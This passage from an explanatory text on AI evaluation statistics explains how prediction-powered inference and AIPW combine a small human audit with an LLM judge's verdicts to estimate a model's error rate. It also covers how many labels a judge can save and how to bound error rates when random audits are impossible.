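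Prediction-powered inference makes an audit more precise. It starts from the audit's error rate and uses a judge's verdicts on the unlabelled items to help correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose people find that 15 percent of the audited answers are wrong. If the judge rejects 21 percent of the audited answers but only 20 percent of the rest, the audit probably contains slightly too many wrong answers. The simplest version of the method subtracts the whole one-point difference and estimates the error rate at 14 percent.

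In general, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \bar y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{rest}} - \bar g_{\text{audit}}),$$

where $\bar y_{\text{audit}}$ is the error rate that people found, $\bar g$ is the judge's average verdict on each set of items, and $\lambda$ is a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The judge's average verdict should be the same on a random audit as on the other items, so the term in brackets averages zero. A judge that rejects far too many answers does so in both groups, and the bias cancels.

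The weight determines how much the judge helps. Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of wrong answers and accepts 90 percent of right ones, the model's error rate is 0.14, and there are many more unlabelled items than labelled ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for a weight of 1, at which a margin of 0.03 takes 472 labels, compared with 514 for the audit alone. The best weight here, 0.53, reduces the number to 323. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states that with the best weight, the method is never worse than the audit alone in large samples, even if the judge's verdicts are useless.

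Augmented inverse-probability weighting, or AIPW, is an older and more general method from research on missing data. It lets the evaluator audit some items more often than others:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i + \frac{A_i}{\varphi_i}\,(y_i - p_i)\right].$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that answer $i$ is wrong, $\varphi_i$ is the probability of auditing it, $A_i$ is 1 if people audited it and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is 1 if they found it wrong. The method starts from the predictions and corrects them using the audit results. If an answer had a one-in-ten chance of being audited, its correction counts ten times, because it stands for ten similar answers. The estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as the evaluator knows the audit probabilities, none of them is zero, and no answer's label influences its prediction.

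Audits are most useful where the outcome is most uncertain. In the example, 57 percent of the answers the judge rejects are wrong, compared with 3.5 percent of those it accepts. The most efficient plan audits rejected answers 2.7 times as often as accepted ones and needs about 257 labels to reach a margin of 0.03.

| Method | Labels for a margin of 0.03 |
|---|---|
| Random audit alone | 514 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 472 |
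| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 323 |
| AIPW, with more audits of rejected answers | 257 |

The evaluator has to estimate the best weight and audit probabilities, usually from a small first round of labels, so the real savings are slightly smaller. Choosing which items to audit may also help less than it does here. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the best audit plan reduced the variance by only about 7 percent compared with auditing every item with equal probability.

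### How many labels can a judge save?

This reduction in labels depends on a fairly accurate judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, methods of this kind cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This is usually the case when a developer evaluates a new model that is better than any existing judge. In the paper's experiments, the reduction was even smaller than this limit.

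Judges are often not accurate enough to save many labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68.3 percent of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better. If each answer is equally likely to win and the judge's mistakes are symmetric, the correlation between their choices is 2 × 0.683 − 1 = 0.366. The largest possible saving is the square of this, or about 13 percent of the labels.

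Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) found similarly small gains in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*. They used public scores from automatic evaluators on two benchmarks, one of human preferences and one of correct answers, and kept between 100 and 400 labels for each estimate. Compared with using labels alone, adding the evaluators' scores, rescaled to match the labels, lowered the mean squared error by about 2.5 percent on the preference benchmark and about 10 percent on the correct-answer benchmark.

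Without rescaling, the scores made the estimates much worse. With 100 labels on the preference benchmark, the original form of prediction-powered inference had a mean squared error of 0.495, compared with 0.0014 for the labels alone. Some evaluators' scores were on a very different scale from the labels, so small chance differences between the audited and unaudited items caused very large corrections. The estimate was still unbiased, but it was too variable to be useful.

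### When a random audit is impossible

Sometimes no one can label a random sample in time. Obradović notes that a common reference test for Alzheimer's disease is an examination of the brain after death. A bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays. For very rare errors, an audit may be too large to be practical. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails on fewer than one item in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 items and find no failures.

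If only some items have labels, and whether an item has one may depend on the outcome, the error rate on the unlabelled items could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If 60 percent of items are labelled and the error rate among them is 10 percent, as with the strict loan officer earlier, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses a language model to narrow such ranges. It assumes that among items with the same outcome, the language model's measurement is unrelated to whether a label exists. For a binary outcome, this means a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on labelled and unlabelled items. Suppose a judge rejects 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones among labelled items, and 24 percent of all unlabelled answers.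 The share of wrong answers among the unlabelled items is then (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. If 60 percent of items are labelled and 10 percent of those are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

This is the label shift assumption again, with the labelled items as the source and the unlabelled ones as the target. If the outcome has more levels than the measurement can distinguish, as when a yes-or-no verdict is used to measure a five-point rating, the calculation gives a range instead of one number. In a semi-synthetic experiment with real customer-service conversations, using the language models' measurements narrowed the ranges for the average rating by about 89 percent. The assumption would fail if the unlabelled items were also harder for the judge, for example because customers with complicated problems were less likely to leave a rating.

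Human labels can also be wrong, especially when people can't reliably check a model's work. Horowitz and Manski's range then applies to the audit itself. If an audit finds an error rate of 14 percent and up to 3 percent of its labels are mistaken, the true rate is between 11 and 17 percent, before allowing for sampling error. More labels of the same quality would not narrow that range, but a more careful review of a random sample of the audit's labels could show how many are wrong and in which direction.
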